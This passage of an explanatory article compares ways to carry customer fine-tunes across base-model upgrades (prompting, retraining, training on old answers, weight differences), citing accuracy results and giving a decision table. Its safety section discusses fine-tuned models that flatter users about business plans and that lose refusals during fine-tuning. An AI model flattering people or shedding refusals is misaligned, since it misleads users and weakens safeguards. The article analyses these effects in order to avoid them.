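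Even an adapter that loaded without changes lost accuracy. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 is a refresh of Qwen3-4B with the same design and vocabulary but different weights. On the refreshed base, the copied adapter was 7.2 points less accurate and missed 23% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. Heirloom lost only 0.8 points.

The results were a little weaker on other tasks. In predicting product ratings on the Qwen 4B upgrade, Heirloom scored 74.5% with all 450 of a user's stored reviews, compared with 75.1% for retraining and 73.8% for the old model. With only 128 reviews, it scored 72.9%. Heirloom roughly matched the old model at writing headlines in a user's style, but retraining did better for nine of the ten users on each Qwen upgrade. Many hosted fine-tunes write text rather than choose from a list, so the headline result is probably more relevant to them.

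The whole 4B upgrade took 38 minutes and used a fifth of the battery on one phone. A host with thousands of fine-tunes would use much faster machines, though its models may also be far larger.

### Retraining on the original data

A customer who still has the labelled examples should usually retrain on them. Retraining was the most accurate method in the table above, and it works however different the two base models are.

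Rerunning the old job may not be enough, however. When Chen and colleagues retrained personal adapters with their original settings, accuracy was 2.3 to 5.1 points below the old models' on the three upgrades. With a lower learning rate, chosen by testing several, it was slightly above the old models' on all three. Customers should therefore set aside some of their data to choose new settings.

Retraining one fine-tune takes a modest amount of computing time, but a host may have many. Xu and colleagues estimate that retraining 2,000 adapters at four hours each would take 8,000 hours on one graphics processor. Their method, ReLoRA, reduces this time by starting from a mixture of the old adapter and the change in the base model. It tests different proportions on 512 examples, then trains the mixture on the customer's data, at first keeping it close to the starting point.

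ReLoRA's best speed-up was on one large dataset, where it reached the target accuracy in 8 hours, compared with 71 hours for retraining from scratch. Final accuracy across six tasks averaged 89.9%, against 88.8% from scratch, so the main benefit is time. The researchers simulated base-model updates by training open models a little further, and the time saving might disappear with a wholly new base model.

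Even when a fine-tune carries across poorly, the result can be a useful starting point for retraining if the data is available. In the OLMo experiments, the model that had fallen to 19.6% reached 78.6% after further fine-tuning, compared with 75.5% from ordinary fine-tuning. But Chen and colleagues' partial copy made retraining worse, so a host should compare both starting points on a few fine-tunes before choosing one for all of them.

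### What happens to safety

Lin, Rinaldi, Gu, Xu, Chen and their colleagues all judged the moved models by task scores. None of them reports whether a moved model refused harmful requests, or whether it kept refusals that the new base had and the old one lacked. These studies therefore provide no direct evidence that moving a fine-tune makes it safer.

The way each method works suggests which faults would survive. A fine-tune may have inherited a fault from its old base, learned it from the customer's examples, or lost some of its refusals as a side effect of training. The table sets out what one would expect in each case:

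| Method | Fault of the old base | Fault learned from the examples | Refusals lost in fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Left behind | Left behind, unless the prompt includes the bad examples | New base's refusals stay |
| Retraining | Left behind | Learned again | New base may lose some too |
| Training on old answers | Copied where the answers show it | Copied where the answers show it | New base may lose some too |
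| Carrying the difference across | Mostly cancels in the subtraction | Carried across | Loss carried across |

If a fine-tune flatters people about their business plans because its old base model did, and the developer has fixed this in the new base, retraining on neutral examples should not bring the flattery back. If the customer's examples were full of praise, retraining on them will teach it again. Training the new base on the old fine-tune's answers would copy the flattery in both cases.

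Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern with ordinary mistakes. Heirloom tended to keep the old model's wrong answers as well as its right ones, while retraining on the users' own labels corrected more of the errors. The same training would reproduce bad advice as closely as it reproduces a harmless wrong film tag.

Training the new model on old answers lets the host read and correct those answers first. It could have a current model rewrite the flattering ones, and it could replace any answer to a dangerous request with the new base's refusal. A weight difference is harder to edit, because nobody can tell by looking at its numbers which ones produce the flattery.

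Retraining can weaken the new base's refusals even when the customer's data is clean. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) cites several studies that found this in other models. The moved model may be safer than the old fine-tune but still fall short of the revised standard, so the host should compare it with both the old fine-tune and the new base.

Researchers could settle much of this by taking two versions of an open model, where only the newer one refuses some category of request, and fine-tuning the older one on harmless data. They could then move the fine-tune to the newer one by each method and count how often the resulting models refuse requests in that category. Repeating this with a fine-tune that has a known fault would show which methods carry the fault over. The tests should include prompts in the customer's usual format, as for any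 repaired fine-tune.

### Choosing a method

Prompting is the safest choice if the new model can do the task, because it doesn't change the new base's weights. The low accuracies without an adapter in the film test came from small models predicting one person's taste. With prompting alone, a current large model would do far better on most business tasks, and customers can test this in an afternoon.

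OpenAI's remaining customers will have little choice if they stay with the company, because its newer models are not open to self-serve fine-tuning. Before 14 January, they should save a wide range of real prompts and their fine-tune's answers to them. They could use these to test a replacement that relies on prompting, or to train a model elsewhere if OpenAI's terms allow it. After the shutdown, only OpenAI could produce more answers from the old model, and only if it had kept the weights.

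The table assumes that prompting alone has not worked, except where it is the only option left.

| Can the new base be fine-tuned? | Data kept | How the bases are related | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Any | Any | Prompt the new model, with good examples if any remain |
| No, but the host can add an old weight difference | Any | New base is the old one trained a little further | Ask the host to carry the difference across, and test it against prompting |
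| Yes | Inputs and correct answers | New base is the old one trained further | Retrain, and try the old difference as a starting point |
| Yes | Inputs and correct answers | Different start or different shape | Retrain from the new base with newly chosen settings |
| Yes | Inputs only | Any | Train on the old fine-tune's answers, after checking them for faults |
| Yes | None, but the old fine-tune still runs | New base is the old one trained a little further | Carry the difference across, and compare it with training on answers to public or generated prompts |
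| Yes | None, but the old fine-tune still runs | Different start or different shape | Train on the old fine-tune's answers to public or generated prompts |
| Yes | None, and nobody can run the old fine-tune | Any | Prompt the new model while collecting new examples |
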